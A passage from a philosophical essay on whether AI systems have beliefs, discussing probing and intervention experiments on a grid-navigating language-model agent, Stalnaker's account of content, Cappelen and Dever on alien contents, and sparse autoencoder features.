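The model's answers to questions give more direct examples of the gap. Okcu and colleagues asked the model about the same grids, for example whether there was a wall directly to the agent's left. They examined three decisions in which the agent had tried to walk into a wall, and in all three the model correctly answered that the way was blocked. They also interrupted the agent's reasoning at many points to see which move it currently favoured. In the decisions where they also asked six questions about its surroundings, it switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six answers were still correct. The answers were still related to its choices, because they helped the researchers predict when it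 was about to abandon a good move.

The researchers then tried to change the agent's choices. When they gave it the grid from one decision and part of the reasoning from another, it usually followed the reasoning. On average, it gave the move that matched the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made on that grid only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding a sentence that called the agent's second choice correct often made it switch, even late in its reasoning. Editing its activations had much less effect. Edits designed to produce a particular move succeeded 3.6 per cent of the time, the same as random edits of equal size. When the researchers replaced all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision, the agent made that decision's move in at most 21 per cent of cases.

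### Whether the agent failed to act on its belief

Someone who defines belief by choice can say that the probes didn't find the agent's beliefs. After the model had reasoned, the probes located the agent's exact square only 13 per cent of the time, although the prompt marks that square and the model can reread the prompt at any time. The probed activations came from the last three tokens of reasoning, and they might contain little about the agent's position because the model had already used that information. In a set of 15 situations, the model's answers about neighbouring walls were all correct, while the probes made several mistakes. Okcu and colleagues warn that their probes don't give direct access to the model's beliefs.

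The three collisions with walls need a different explanation, because the model's own answers were correct in those cases. A choice theorist could use an access table again and say that the information was available for answering questions but not for choosing a move. A representationalist could say that the agent believed the way was blocked and failed to act on that belief, just as someone who knows that an electrician has moved the light switch may still reach for its old position. Stalnaker's account also allows for such failures, because it defines belief by dispositions, which don't have to show themselves every time, rather than by whatever makes sense of the latest action. A few collisions therefore don't refute either view.

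The activation edits don't settle the question, because they targeted the agent's choice of move and not its representation of the grid. A better test would change the decoded position, as researchers did with the Othello board. If the agent then moved as though it were at the new position, there would be a strong case for calling the decoded state its belief. If only its answers about the grid changed, the state would be guiding its answers but not its moves.

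If the agent did fail to act on a belief, researchers should also be able to find what interfered and remove it. The effect of a single added sentence suggests looking in the agent's reasoning, where it may have written something that favoured the blocked direction. The researchers could delete that sentence, let the agent continue, and see whether it avoided the wall. If it did, and also avoided walls when planning a whole route, it would be reasonable to say that it had believed the way was blocked all along. If it kept hitting walls whatever its reasoning contained, the information it could report wouldn't be a belief that guides its movements.

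These experiments could settle most practical disagreements about the agent, but not the representationalist's original claim. Two systems might respond identically to every prompt and still have very different internal states. The representationalist would say they could differ in belief, while the choice theorist would say they differ only in how they work. More probing wouldn't resolve this, because the two theorists disagree about which internal differences count as differences in belief.

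### Contents that no human sentence expresses

Researchers who train a probe or write a bet normally begin with a claim they can put into words. Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that some AI systems might have contents that no human language can express. They imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and identifies a crucial factor. It gives some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system as examples. The factor might be a new disease, in which case people would only need a name for it. But it might not fit categories such as disease or violence at all, and people might struggle to work out what kind of thing it was.

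A system that produces English sentences might still have contents very different from those of human minds, since it could use a sentence like "Lucie is high risk" to mean something that people don't mean by it. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever add that researchers shouldn't use tests designed for human minds to decide whether systems with such contents have minds.

If human languages have nothing that matches a content, nobody can translate it. Cappelen and Dever suggest two other ways to communicate with such a system. One is "bridging", or finding a human content that is similar, overlaps with the alien one or plays a corresponding role, much as "I am in pain" reports what "ouch" expresses. But when the system's categories cut across human ones, the two contents may have little in common. The other is "integration", in which people start using the alien content themselves.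 They could introduce a word for the factor, such as "gloobish". If the word only means "whatever makes the system's red light flash", people learn nothing new about the factor. The word would have to mean the factor itself, and it isn't clear what relation to the system people would need for that.

Stalnaker's account can, in principle, handle a factor of this kind. The content of Fido's belief could be a definite set of worlds even though no convenient sentence expresses it, and the same is true of the system's belief. Suppose the system also decides where to send doctors. An observer could record which situations lead it to make the same decisions, and so identify some of the possibilities it treats alike. But those observations will fit many different sets of worlds, and without a concept of the factor, the observer won't know how to extend the pattern to new situations except by consulting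 the system. And if the factor happens to be the same in every situation the observer chooses to test, the system's choices won't reveal that it makes the distinction.

Ordinary probes are less suited to the task because someone has to label the training examples. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. They are small networks trained to re-express a model's activations using a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Chalmers discusses a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet that used 34 million features. One responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. Just under half of the features seemed to have an understandable meaning, though Claude itself interpreted them. Some of the others might represent things people have no words for, but they might also be noise, or quantities that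 help the network compute without representing anything. Chalmers accepts that a thought log might need new notation for propositions that no existing language can express.

Researchers could investigate an unexplained feature by collecting inputs that activate it, then strengthening or weakening it and seeing which of the system's choices change. If weakening a feature made the life-expectancy system send doctors to the wrong towns, that would be evidence that the feature carried information the system was using, even if nobody could say what the information was.

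Cappelen and Dever likewise think that not just any property can give something content. They imagine someone who claims that a pet rock is saying it is snowing, because it has quartz crystals on its upper left side. To reject this claim without ruling out unfamiliar contents, they ask what contents are for. Contents can, for example, help make sense of what a system does and how it moves from one state to another. A feature that had no effect on what the system did would be no better a candidate for giving it content than the crystals are for the rock.

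The most alien contents under discussion have no truth conditions, so they are neither true nor false in any possible world. A system that drew maps might keep changing its methods until its maps combined space, time and politics in ways that nobody could interpret. If the maps had contents without truth conditions, an observer couldn't describe those contents as sets of worlds, as Stalnaker's account does, and a probe for truth would have no truth values to detect. The observer might still be able to predict how the maps affected the system's choices, but would need some notion other than belief to explain that effect.
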